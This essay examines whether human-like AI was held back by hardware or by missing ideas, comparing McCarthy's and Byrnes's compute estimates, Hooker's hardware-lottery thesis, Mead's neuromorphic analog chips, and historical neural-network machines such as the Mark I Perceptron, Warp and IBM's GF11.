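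| Claim | Hardware that would be enough | Rough speed, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, 1976 | Computers of the day, such as the PDP-10 | 10⁶ |
| McCarthy, 2007 | Computers of about 1977 | 10⁶ to 10⁸ |
| Yudkowsky, as Byrnes quotes him | Home computer of 1995, after centuries of work | 10⁸ |
| Byrnes, 2023 | Gaming computer of 2023 | 8 × 10¹³ |

Byrnes's gaming computer is about as fast as the best supercomputer of 2005. If he is right, hardware good enough to run a human-level mind existed for fifteen years before GPT-3, but his estimate does not support McCarthy's claim about 1976.

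### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but their remarks together suggest this version:

1. Intelligence comes from running the right program, and a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can run any program.
2. Brains evolved, and nobody designed them for economy, so a program could match a brain with less computation than the brain performs.
3. The AI methods that people know waste most of their computation.
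4. A program therefore exists that is cheap enough for the computers of about 1970.
5. Researchers at the time could have found it.

If human-like AI is defined by what a system does, the first step of the argument holds, since programs on ordinary digital chips now converse and write software. But the rest of the argument depends on how much time and memory is "enough".

The claim about brains is plausible but not quantified. McCarthy wrote that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Moravec partly agreed, because he thought that evolution, which builds in stages from cells to organs to animals, produces designs less efficient than the best possible. But he also pointed out that natural selection removes spare neurons because they use energy, and that biologists who had traced the wiring of sea slugs and locusts found clever, efficient circuits.

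Chess gives the best evidence that a brain can be far larger than a particular task requires. Byrnes estimates that a network of fewer than 50 million weights can play better than any person. A honeybee has about a billion synapses, and a human brain has about 100 trillion, some two million times as many as the task requires. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who suggested in 2018 that a mind no cleverer than a crow, but built for science, might outdo human scientists. That may be so, but the rules of chess fit on a page, while a system that converses on any subject has to store knowledge about the world, however well it is designed.

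Byrnes doubts that evolution wasted much. He guesses that perhaps half the brain's effort goes to things an AI could do without, such as smell, and expects larger savings because chips and neurons are good at different operations. Some forecasters instead assume that computers will be less efficient than brains. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* describes a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that starts from about 10²⁴ FLOP for thirty years of human learning, then multiplies by a factor centred on 1,000 to allow for this inefficiency.

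Known methods waste computation. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro complained that most weights in a neural network are irrelevant to most inputs, yet the computer multiplies by all of them. Training also adjusts many weights that are irrelevant to a given example. Some newer networks avoid part of this waste by running only a few of their sections for each input.

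The waste looks much smaller when we compare a language model with the part of the brain that handles language. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, one of Byrnes's critics estimated that this part of the brain performs about 10²² operations while a person grows up. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, thirty times as many. Byrnes made a similar comparison for running and concluded that GPT-3 does about ten times more thinking per operation than the brain. He seems to have left out the backward sweep, which would reduce this advantage to about three. Both comparisons assume that GPT-3 and the language areas do roughly equal work, which is very uncertain, but neither suggests that neural networks need a million times as much computation as brains.

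### How cheap the program would have to be

Steps two and three support the conclusion that some cheaper program exists. McCarthy's claim needs one that is cheap enough for a particular machine.

Byrnes's calculation gives a useful comparison. He takes 100 trillion synapses, each passing on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and allows one FLOP per signal:

10¹⁴ × (0.1 to 1) × 1 = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

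He would then divide by about 100, because a programmer who understood what the brain computes could write it directly instead of imitating neurons. Byrnes admits that he gives no justification for this number, but in December 2025 he added an illustration. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3,000-megahertz computer, whereas imitations with small errors had run the same games well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. Reproducing the games without exactly imitating the circuits therefore reduced the processor speed needed by a factor of about 120. The example shows that such a reduction is possible for some systems, but not that it is possible for the brain.

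With the division by 100, a human-level mind needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. The fastest supercomputers reached those speeds between 1993 and 1997. A PDP-10 was still at least 100,000 times too slow, so even this optimistic estimate is far above McCarthy's.

Memory is just as serious a problem. The PDP-10 could address 262,144 words of 36 bits, or about 1.2 megabytes, which is roughly the text of *Moby-Dick*. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes. In June 2024 he said he was more comfortable with 100 gigabytes as the limit, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. Either limit is thousands of times more than a PDP-10 could address. A large disk drive of the early 1970s added about 100 megabytes, but it was far slower than main memory.

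A program can sometimes make up for a small memory by recalculating things instead of storing them, just as a calculator can work out a sine instead of looking it up in a table. But recalculating takes more computation. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, therefore objected that Byrnes could not assume both a small memory and a low FLOP count. The objection may mean that Byrnes's estimate is too low by a factor of about 100. It is a bigger problem for McCarthy's view, because his computers were short of both speed and memory.

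Typed conversation is the most favourable case for him. A PDP-10 running a small language model with a billion weights would take at least half an hour to produce each word. At one byte per weight, the model is also about a thousand times too big for the machine's memory. A program a thousand times smaller would fit, and would produce a word every few seconds. That reduction is less daunting than the figures from the brain, but billion-weight models are much weaker than the best ones, so a program for skilled work would need a larger reduction.

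A program that can hold a good conversation might fit in a PDP-10's memory. There are 2 to the power of 9.4 million ways to fill that memory, a number with 2.8 million digits, and nobody can rule out that one of them is such a program. A guess either way would be worth little, because there is no known theory of how small a mind can be.

### Whether anyone could have found it

The same enormous number is a reason to doubt that researchers could have found the program. Moravec noted in 1976 that finding the best arrangement of parts usually means examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. Engineers avoid this search by designing small pieces and combining them, which takes much less time but produces something bigger and slower than the best design. The first working AI would therefore probably be inefficient and need a more powerful computer than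 the best design would.

Programmers faced the same trade-off in choosing a language. Moravec estimated that a vision program in interpreted Lisp, the language McCarthy had invented for AI, needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power as one in hand-tuned machine code. But Lisp programs were easier to write, so researchers who wanted to try many ideas gave up much of the little speed they had. The program McCarthy had in mind would have needed both a new idea and very efficient code.

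Slow machines also limited what people could learn from experiments. Moravec wrote in 1998 that research careers are too short, and computer memories too small, for experiments much more elaborate than those already tried. McCarthy could reply that a theorist doesn't need a computer, as Einstein didn't. His joke about Newtons and Einsteins suggests that he expected the missing ideas to come from thought, but very able people have worked for decades and nobody has yet found them that way.

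Learning makes the problem harder. Suppose someone in the 1990s had owned a supercomputer exactly as fast as a brain and had known the right learning method. If the machine learned as a person does, it would have needed about twenty years to become an adult engineer, and the researchers would have got one result. Byrnes points out that this is still little computation by the standards of language models. Raising an engineer takes only about twenty times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work, whereas he cites an estimate of several hundred million for the same ratio in AI. But the lower ratio helps only people who already know the method, because those still looking for it have to try many methods that fail.

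To get round this, McCarthy favoured writing common-sense facts into the program in mathematical logic, so that the computer would not have to learn them as a child does. By 2007 the largest such project, Cyc, contained what he called a "large but spotty collection" of facts, and he thought AI was furthest from human level in common sense.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that a future type of AI might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent. If a method within reach in 1970 had needed so little research, a single laboratory could have done the work. But his estimate covers only the research done once somebody is already developing the right method, not the search for that method. Far more than 30 person-years have gone into AI since 1956.

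### What large trained models change

The success of large language models since 2020 counts against part of McCarthy's view. He wrote in 2007 that programs had plenty of speed and memory, and that their abilities corresponded to the mechanisms "that program designers understand well enough to put in programs". The second claim is no longer true, because developers now train a network to predict text and it acquires abilities that they cannot explain from its weights, which Yudkowsky described in 2021 as "giant inscrutable vectors of floating-point numbers". McCarthy also thought that programs did not yet understand language well enough to learn much by reading, but language models learned language itself that way.

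Yudkowsky, who had expected insight to matter more, said in September 2021 that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity general systems required and how fast they improved with more compute. This is better evidence than the same remark from someone who had always thought hardware was the main limit.

At times, researchers felt a lack of ideas more than a shortage of machines. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled in 2024 that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. That changed with GPT-3, which showed that a larger model of the same kind did better on many practical tasks. Karpathy's recollection supports the view that algorithms were the main limit on progress in 2011, but it is one researcher's impression. Only a year later, researchers put more computing power to good use in AlexNet.

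None of this rules out a program that needs far less computation. A system that succeeds with 10²³ FLOP shows that 10²³ is enough, but not whether 10¹⁵ would have been. Byrnes's main reason for doubting his own estimate is that researchers may miss an important principle that brains use and make up for it with more computation. The history of AI since 2020 would look much the same if they had done so.

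Training a large model may be the best way to get a small one. Byrnes notes that developers get better results by training a big network and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. He attributes this to a learner needing spare room for many false hypotheses that it can discard afterwards. If so, a finished mind could run on a modest computer, as McCarthy held, but still require a powerful one to produce, as Moravec held.

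### What could refute the view

McCarthy's test makes his view very hard to refute. If a program needed heavy computation to match human performance, he took that as proof that its designers didn't understand how to do the task efficiently. He gave Deep Blue as an example. By this rule, a failure shows that ideas are missing, as does a success that takes a large computer, and a success on a small computer would also support his view.

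A few hardware limits apply however good the program is. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec wrote that the belief that existing hardware was enough was plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of data every second. Processing a million-point image ten times a second takes 10⁷ operations a second even at one operation per point, which is ten times what a PDP-10 could do. McCarthy's machine therefore couldn't handle real-time vision at that resolution unless the program ignored most of the picture. This limit doesn't affect typed conversation, because a person types only a few characters a second.

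Nobody has established a comparable lower limit for reasoning and language. McCarthy noted that no general method can prove that a program is the shortest for its job. Proving that a program uses the least computation is a different problem, but it seems no easier for something as loosely defined as intelligence.

If developers kept reducing the computation needed for a given level of skill, but progress then stalled for decades at a level far above what a PDP-10 could provide, it would become hard to believe that McCarthy's program exists. A program that could hold a good conversation on a computer with a megabyte of memory would prove him right that such a program could exist. But if developing it had required a data centre, that would not show that anyone could have written it in 1970.

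## The view that the wrong kind of computer was built

Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about how fast a computer AI needed, but both had ordinary general-purpose computers in mind. Other writers blame the design of those computers, arguing that engineers spent decades improving machines badly suited to neural networks.

The best-known statement of this complaint is *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google. Hooker says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. An idea that loses can look like a bad one for a very long time. For example, Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he had trouble making precise enough parts. Engineers rediscovered its main principles about a century later, when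 they had electronics.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had backpropagation and the convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image. But most of the field didn't take deep networks seriously until after AlexNet in 2012. Hooker calls the intervening years the "lost decades" and blames them largely on incompatible hardware.

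### One channel between processor and memory

An ordinary computer keeps its program and data in memory, and a separate processor does the arithmetic. Everything that passes between them uses one channel, so the processor often has to wait. Engineers call this limit the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician who described the design in 1945.

A neural network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights. The processor fetches the weights one at a time, multiplies each by the corresponding input and adds the product to the unit's running total. This takes two million FLOP for the whole layer. The 1,000 inputs can stay close to the processor, but there are too many weights for that, so at four bytes each, four million bytes have to pass through the channel from memory.

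Suppose the processor can do 100 million FLOP a second and the channel can carry 40 million bytes a second. The arithmetic takes 0.02 seconds and the fetching 0.1 seconds, so the processor is idle for four fifths of the time, and one ten times faster would not finish any sooner.

The units in the layer don't depend on each other's results, so a thousand small circuits could compute them all at once. If each circuit stored its unit's weights locally, only the inputs and outputs would have to cross the channel, which is 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

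Many slow circuits also do more work per watt than one fast circuit. John McCalpin, an engineer who has measured computers' memory systems since the early 1990s, gave the reasons in the University of Texas at Austin's *SC16 Invited Talk* (2016). Simple circuits are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, and slowing a circuit reduces its power use more than its speed. If halving the speed cuts the power to a quarter, two slow circuits do the work of one fast circuit on half the power.

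Graphics processors (GPUs) have hundreds or thousands of simple units, because drawing a picture means doing the same calculation for many points. Researchers began to train neural networks on them in the 2000s, which Hooker calls a fluke. She compares two projects to show how much GPUs helped. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

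### The lost decades

Google's 16,000 cores had already trained the network, so the comparison shows that ordinary processors could do it, but at greater expense. Hooker also writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks of several layers on ordinary processors, which is too strong. In *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), Yann LeCun recalls that a typical research workstation of the 1990s did about 10 million FLOP a second and could take weeks to train a simple convolutional network. But the networks worked, and by the late 1990s his team's system was reading between 10 and 20 per cent of all bank cheques in the United States.

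The memory channel is also a weaker explanation for slow training than it first appears, because the processor can fetch a weight once and apply it to a hundred training examples before fetching the next. In the invented layer above, the arithmetic for a hundred examples takes two seconds and the fetching still takes 0.1 seconds, so the processor is almost always busy. LeCun describes such batching as the way current hardware keeps its memory traffic down. It works only if the computer has fast memory next to the processor to hold the examples. The bottleneck is therefore worst for a trained network that processes one input at a time.

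The dates don't fit this view well either. In *A Survey of Memory Bandwidth and Machine Balance*, written in about 1995, McCalpin noted that ten years earlier a floating-point operation had often taken ten times as long as a memory access. By the time he wrote, the fastest processors could do 100 or more such operations while they waited for one item from main memory. Slow arithmetic was therefore the problem in the mid-1980s, when backpropagation came into general use. The gap between arithmetic and memory speed opened during the 1990s. McCalpin (1996) found that at several manufacturers the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed grew by about 73 per cent a year from 1990 to 1995, a roughly fifteenfold increase. Supercomputers of the time mostly avoided this problem because they could load or store about one number for every operation.

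The imbalance then kept growing. According to *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems* (2021), a processor chip's arithmetic speed was rising by 50 to 60 per cent a year, while the capacity of its memory channel was rising by only about 23 per cent. Deep learning succeeded while the bottleneck was getting worse, so the bottleneck alone cannot have held it back.

These objections don't refute Hooker's broader point that cheap parallel arithmetic arrived late, but other things arrived late too. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) calls the hardware account "obviously an incomplete explanation". It points out that the internet made data and labels far cheaper, and that researchers accumulated dozens of small improvements to training, such as better starting weights. Researchers had also wrongly believed that training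 a deep network would usually get stuck, and that a large network would memorise its examples instead of learning from them. LeCun attributes the resurgence to better methods, larger data sets, cheap GPUs and free software.

Hooker herself writes that a breakthrough needs several things to go right at once and that a single deficiency can prevent it. This makes suitable hardware a necessary condition, which is a weaker claim than that hardware was the main reason human-like AI was not built earlier. She also concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

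### Mead's argument from energy

GPUs and ordinary processors are both digital. A more radical proposal is to build circuits that work like nerves. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, argued for this in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) by comparing the energy that brains and chips use.

A microprocessor of the time did about 10 million operations a second on one watt, which is 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. Mead estimated that the brain did 10¹⁶ operations a second on a few watts, or roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. By this estimate, the brain was a billion times more energy-efficient.

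He then explained why a digital operation used about a million times as much energy as switching one transistor. A factor of 100 came from the wires, which take far more charge than the transistors they connect. The remaining factor of 10,000 came from switching about 10,000 transistors for each operation. A digital chip needs so many because it reduces every signal to a 0 or a 1 and has to build multiplication out of thousands of switches.

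An analog circuit computes directly with the electrical behaviour of its transistors. *Neuromorphic Engineering* (Mead, 2022) describes an arrangement in which a charge trapped inside a transistor represents the weight and a voltage represents the input. The resulting current is roughly the product of the two. If a thousand of these transistors feed the same wire, their currents add up without extra circuitry. Each transistor both stores its weight and does the multiplication, so the circuit never has to move the weight.

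Mead's group had built chips on related principles, including an artificial retina that compares the brightness of each point with that of its surroundings. Mead estimated that the chips used about 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, 10,000 times less than a digital design made with the same technology. He also thought analog systems used silicon 100 times more efficiently than digital ones.

The table compares his figures with those for two later digital chips. LeCun's laboratory built its 2010 system on a reconfigurable chip, and Mead (2022) gives the H100's power as 700 watts.

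| System | Joules per operation |
|---|---|
| Whole digital computer, 1990 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Digital microprocessor, 1990 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Best digital chip Mead could foresee in 1990 | 10⁻⁹ |
| LeCun's digital system, 2010 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Mead's analog chips, 1990 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Nvidia H100, at its rated speed | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Brain, by Mead's estimate | 10⁻¹⁶ |

Mead expected digital chips to improve by only another factor of 100 before they reached physical limits. They have since improved by a factor of more than 100,000, and the H100 uses less energy per operation than his analog chips did. Comparing two brightnesses is a cruder operation than multiplying two numbers, however, so only the large differences in the table mean much.

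Mead's figure for the brain is probably too favourable as well. If the brain sends 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second, as Byrnes estimates, and runs on about 20 watts, it uses between 2 × 10⁻¹³ and 2 × 10⁻¹² joules per signal, about as much as an H100 uses per operation. The brain would still have been at least 50,000 times more efficient than the microprocessors of 1990, so Mead had good reason to look for another way to compute.

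### The counterfactual in four premises

Mead did not claim that neuromorphic chips would have produced human-like AI decades early. The strongest argument for that claim takes his figures and adds four premises:

1. Manufacturers could have made suitable circuits decades ago.
2. The circuits could have held and connected enough weights.
3. Researchers knew a learning rule for these circuits, or would soon have found one.
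4. The result would have been general, and not limited to narrow tasks.

If all four were true, the gain could have been very large. A sponsor with $10 billion in 1990 would have needed to make a modern training run about 10,000 times cheaper. Mead thought analog chips could use 10,000 times less power and 100 times less silicon. The silicon figure is the better guide, because most of the money would have gone on hardware rather than electricity. On the price curve between ENIAC and Titan, a hundredfold saving would have put the run within the sponsor's budget in about 2001.

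The first premise is true of the 1980s. Over eight years, Mead's group designed and tested hundreds of trial chips and several dozen complete systems, all made on standard commercial production lines. Transistors that trap a charge had been on sale since 1971. The premise is much weaker for the 1960s, when engineers had to assemble small networks from separate components.

### Room for the weights and the wires

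Chips in the early 1970s had too few transistors for the second premise to hold. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300. An ordinary computer can work with so few by reusing one arithmetic circuit. Analog hardware can't reuse circuits as easily because, as LeCun points out, every weight needs its own fixed memory cell.

By 1990 far more devices fit on a wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips. Mead's retina chip had about 100,000 devices, and each wafer yielded several hundred chips, so a wafer of such chips held tens of millions of devices. A billion weights would have filled about 30 wafers at one device per weight, or about 300 at ten, and a government could have paid for either.

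Connecting the weights would have been harder. Mead calculated how much wiring each neuron needs as a network spreads over a larger area. If wires of every length are equally common, a network 100 times wider needs 100 times as much wire per neuron, and the wire soon takes up all the space. If the number of wires falls with the square of their length, the wiring per neuron grows only with the logarithm of the width, so going from a width of 100 to 10,000 doubles it. Mead concluded that brains limit their wiring this way.

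The layers of a language model are not built mostly from short connections in this way. A single layer fits on a grid, with inputs along the rows and outputs down the columns. But in 1990 a billion weights would have covered thousands of chips, and a signal that leaves a chip takes at least 100 times as long and 1,000 times as much energy as one that stays on it, according to Mead's 2022 review. In 1990 Mead hoped to avoid this by not cutting the wafer into separate chips. He argued that analog circuits run cool enough for that and could learn to ignore faulty parts. Cerebras has since made a wafer-sized processor, but it is digital, uses 20 kilowatts and needs water cooling.

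### Precision and training

Analog circuits are also imprecise. When Mead's group shone uniform light on an early version of the retina, it produced a random pattern, because no two transistors were the same. A later version used ultraviolet light to shift the trapped charges until the differences cancelled out.

Noise also builds up in an analog circuit, because each step passes its errors on to the next, whereas a digital circuit restores every signal to a clean 0 or 1 at each step. If each layer adds an independent error of 1 per cent, the total error after a hundred layers is about 10 per cent. Mead now thinks a practical design would have to clean up its signals every few layers.

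A trained network can tolerate small errors, but training depends on very small changes. Suppose an analog cell can hold only 64 values between −1 and 1, spaced about 0.03 apart. If the learning rule gives an update of 0.001, the cell's value does not change, even if the update is repeated.

Engineers have not solved this problem. IBM Research's *New algorithms open possibilities for training AI models on analog chips* describes cells that wear out under the billions or trillions of adjustments that training requires. Two cells given the same pulse may also change by different amounts. In 2024, the IBM team published learning methods that reduced the errors in simulations, but larger networks still performed worse than they should, and the team did not know why. Mead himself wrote in 2022 that training is "much harder" than running a network, and that backpropagation in analog circuits would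 require major inventions.

Engineers today therefore usually train a network on digital machines and copy its weights to the analog chip. In 1990 they would probably have had to do the same. Analog chips might have made a finished model cheap to run, but nobody would have had the model, because training it would have been as expensive as before. This is the most serious objection to the analog version of the argument.

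### A learning rule for spikes

Many neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely by communicating in pulses, or spikes. IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* (2017) explains that a spiking unit sends a pulse only after it has received enough pulses within a certain time. Units that receive no pulses stay inactive, which saves energy.

The same feature makes them hard to train. Backpropagation relies on slopes, but raising a weight from 0.50 to 0.51 usually leaves a spiking unit's output unchanged, so the slope is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. At the point where the unit starts to fire, its output jumps and has no slope. LeCun wrote in 2019 that no learning method for spiking networks had come close to the accuracy of backpropagation with continuous values. Researchers have since narrowed the gap by treating the jump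 as a smooth curve during training, but they mostly train these networks on GPUs.

Brains learn, so some good learning rule for spiking networks must exist. Hooker notes that brains seem to use local adjustments that scientists do not yet understand well. But finding that rule requires a new idea, so for spiking chips the third premise comes close to McCarthy's view that AI lacked ideas more than machines.

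The evidence that owning the chips would have helped researchers find the rule sooner is poor. In 2017, 27 years after Mead made his case, Steve Furber, leader of a large neuromorphic project at the University of Manchester, said that nobody had yet shown a high-volume use in which such systems beat the alternative. But few people had been looking. The field's main conference drew a few hundred people that year, while deep learning meetings drew thousands.

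### General or narrow

Mead's systems each did a particular job, such as tracking a bright spot or locating a sound. Low energy use does not make a system general. The language models of the 2020s became general because developers trained large networks on enormous amounts of varied text, and those networks use a design that nobody had in 1990.

That design, the transformer, would have been awkward to run on an analog chip of the time. A transformer often multiplies two signals that both change with every input, but a grid of trapped charges multiplies a changing input by a fixed weight. Engineers would have needed to add different circuits to multiply two changing signals.

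Researchers who built their networks in silicon would also have had to change the hardware repeatedly. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. These are recent figures, and Mead's hundreds of trial chips show that small designs were much cheaper to change. Still, a programmer can try a new network in an afternoon. The deep learning of the 2010s grew out of dozens of small changes to networks and their training, so the field would probably have moved more slowly if each change had required a new chip.

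Hooker's recent example of this danger is capsule networks, an experimental design for recognising images that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and on chips made for neural networks. Specialised machines built in 1990 would have favoured the networks of that time. LeCun attributes the failure of the early neural-network hardware partly to this inflexibility.

### Digital chips built for neural networks

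The argument is much stronger for digital chips designed for neural networks, which people often confuse with neuromorphic chips. These digital chips do the same arithmetic as an ordinary computer, so backpropagation works on them. They can keep the weights in ordinary memory and load them as needed, which lets a few thousand arithmetic circuits serve a network of any size. Designers can also leave much of the chip programmable. Liu, Strachan and Basu (2021) acknowledge in *Prospects for Analog Circuits in Deep Networks* that attention moved to such chips as deep learning advanced, although analog circuits can be very efficient.

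Mead reported in 1990 that digital chips needed 10 to 100 times less power if they kept data close to where they used it. Google's Tensor Processing Unit, in use at the company by 2015, works this way. It has a 256-by-256 grid of multipliers, and each passes its numbers directly to its neighbours instead of returning them to memory. Google claimed the chip did 30 to 80 times as many operations per joule as CPUs and GPUs of its generation when running trained networks.

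Schmidhuber's rule is that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, so a 10- to 100-fold saving equals five to ten years of ordinary progress. On the price curve used above, $10 billion would then have bought the modern training run between 2001 and 2007, instead of in about 2012. This probably overstates the gain, because Google's figures are for energy rather than price and for running networks rather than training them. Titan's price also already includes part of the saving, since it contained more than 18,000 GPUs.

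Better digital chips might therefore have made the computation affordable up to a decade earlier, but not in the 1970s or 1980s. The sponsor would also have needed to know what to train. The transformer dates only from 2017, so a chip designer in 2001 would have had no reason to plan for it.

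## Neural-network machines built since the 1950s, at IBM and elsewhere

Researchers began building special machines for neural networks in 1951, when Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built SNARC. By about 1990, companies were selling special chips for these networks. IBM took part at almost every stage of this history, which is a test of the claim that human-like AI would have come sooner with better-suited hardware.

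### Simulated nerve cells on the IBM 704

Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal. In the mid-1950s his team tested a theory of the brain by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Cells that are often active together should then form groups, which he called cell assemblies and considered the units of thought.

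*Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain* (1956) describes how Rochester's team programmed two IBM computers, the 701 and then the faster 704, to simulate a net of nerve cells step by step. Cell assemblies formed in an initially unorganised net, and some grew or broke up. The team also found a plausible mechanism for short-term memory. But the assemblies did not yet behave as the theory required, and the team planned to change both the theory and the program. The computers were slow, but the team could still use them to show that the theory was incomplete.

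### The Mark I Perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed a network called the perceptron that learned to classify pictures. He wanted to build it as a machine but first demonstrated it as a program. According to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*, that demonstration used an IBM 704 at the US Weather Bureau in Washington, and the pictures were white cards with one black dot each.

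The Mark I Perceptron was working by 1960. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a camera with 400 light sensors in place of film, arranged in a 20 by 20 square. Wires ran from the sensors, effectively at random, to 512 association units. Each association unit switched on when enough of its inputs were active, and then passed a voltage to one of up to eight response units. A response unit switched on if the sum of the voltages reaching it exceeded a threshold, and the pattern of response lights was the machine's output.

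Only the 512 voltages changed with training, so the Mark I had 512 adjustable weights. Each weight was the position of a knob on a variable resistor, like the volume knob on a radio, turned by a small electric motor. In one training method, the operator showed the machine a picture and flipped a switch for each response light that was wrong. The motors of the active units then turned in the direction that weakened the wrong answer, and the operator checked every few seconds whether the light had changed. At full voltage, a knob turned a sixteenth of a revolution per minute. Erasing the memory before a new experiment took about twenty minutes, and the manual's advice was to wait until you could no longer hear the motors.

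The advantage of building the network as a machine was that all 512 motors could turn at once, but they were so slow that this gained little. O'Connor (2022), in *Undercover Algorithm*, puts the IBM 704's speed at about 4,000 operations a second. At that speed, it would have needed about a quarter of a second to adjust 512 weights once, and perhaps a few more seconds to work out which association units were active. The general-purpose computer was therefore roughly as fast as the special machine, and it could also run other programs.

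O'Connor traced the Mark I's final years through declassified documents from the US Central Intelligence Agency. From 1963 to 1966, the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which examined film from spy planes and satellites, tried to turn the perceptron into a tool for its staff. The staff had been working enormous amounts of overtime, and John Cain, the centre's head of research, hoped that a machine could set aside the many pictures in which nothing had changed. But the perceptron needed every picture to have the same scale and orientation, which is rare in aerial photographs. The centre's next contract for automatic recognition, in January 1966, did not include the perceptron, and the machine went to the Smithsonian Institution in 1967.

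O'Connor attributes the failure to a lack of fast processors, large collections of images and enough storage, all of which were still decades away. But there was also no good way to train more than one layer of weights, and a Mark I with faster motors would still have had a fixed random first layer.

Rosenblatt's group built one more perceptron in hardware, this one for sound, and called it Tobermory after the talking cat in a story by Saki. It had 12,000 weights. According to the Computer History Museum, each was a magnetic core with about a hundred distinguishable levels, so no part had to turn to change a weight.

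### Counting connections

Special machines came back in the second half of the 1980s, when researchers could train several layers with backpropagation. Their speeds are measured in connections per second, where a connection is one weight. Misra and Saha (2010), in *Artificial neural networks in hardware*, distinguish the speed of a network that is only running from its speed in training, when the machine must also calculate and apply the weight changes. Many papers of the time used "connections per second" for both.

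As in a language model, training takes at most about six FLOP per connection for each example. Connections from the network's inputs take only four, because there is no earlier layer to carry the error back to.

The usual benchmark was NETtalk, a network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. It had 203 inputs, 60 units in the middle, 26 outputs and 13,826 connections. Its makers had trained it on a minicomputer at about 50,000 connections per second.

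### Three parallel computers, 1988 to 1990

Warp was a parallel computer from Carnegie Mellon University, paid for by the US defence research agency and sold by General Electric for about $350,000. It had ten processors in a row, each rated at 10 million FLOP a second. *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed* (Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues, 1988) describes two ways of running neural networks on it. The first version gave each processor a tenth of the network, which limited the network's size and left processors waiting for their own memory. The second gave nine of the processors the whole network and different training examples, and sent the weights past them one after another. Each processor used a weight on ten examples before the next weight arrived, and the tenth processor added up the changes. This version reached 17 million connections per second on NETtalk, 340 times the original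 speed.

Researchers used Warp to train a network of 105,084 connections to find the road in a camera image, for a self-driving van that carried a Warp on board. Forty passes through 50,000 simulated road images took about three and a half hours, so an experiment that would have taken months on an ordinary minicomputer could be run overnight. The whole job is about 10¹² FLOP, which an H100 at its rated speed does in a thousandth of a second.

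The Connection Machine CM-2, from the company Thinking Machines, took parallelism much further. It had up to 65,536 very simple processors, each handling one bit at a time, and every 32 of them shared a floating-point unit. In *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues calculated that a full-size machine would process 40 million connections per second in training and 180 million when only running. They had measured 2.5 million in training on a machine with a sixteenth of the processors. Their example network learned to clean up pictures of letters and digits in which 30 per cent of the points were random.

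Physicists at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, had designed a computer called GF11 for calculations about the particles inside atomic nuclei. It had 566 processors, each rated at 20 million FLOP a second, and 1.14 gigabytes of memory. Michael Witbrock, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, had been training networks to recognise spoken digits on a smaller supercomputer, where one run took about a week. IBM offered him and Marco Zagha the use of GF11.

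*An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11* (Witbrock and Zagha, 1989) reports a speed of 901 million connections per second for the forward and backward passes together. That was more than fifty times Warp's speed in 1988, although only 356 of GF11's processors were working reliably. The figure excludes the time to load the training data because the disks were not working. The hardware made so many errors that the program replaced absurdly large weight changes with zero.

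GF11's speed depended heavily on how its processors exchanged results. Each processor held a copy of the network and its own share of the examples, and after each pass the processors had to add up their weight changes. When they passed the changes round in a ring, 128 processors reached 222 million connections per second but 512 reached only 84 million, because each change had to travel past every processor. Adding the changes in pairs, then pairs of pairs, took nine steps for 512 processors and raised their speed to 1,231 million. The hardware faults made the results of that run wrong but did not affect its timing. Programming also made a large difference on the Connection Machine. Witbrock and Zagha estimated that a newer program for the CM-2 ran at 400 to 650 million connections per second, at least ten times as fast as Zhang and colleagues' version.

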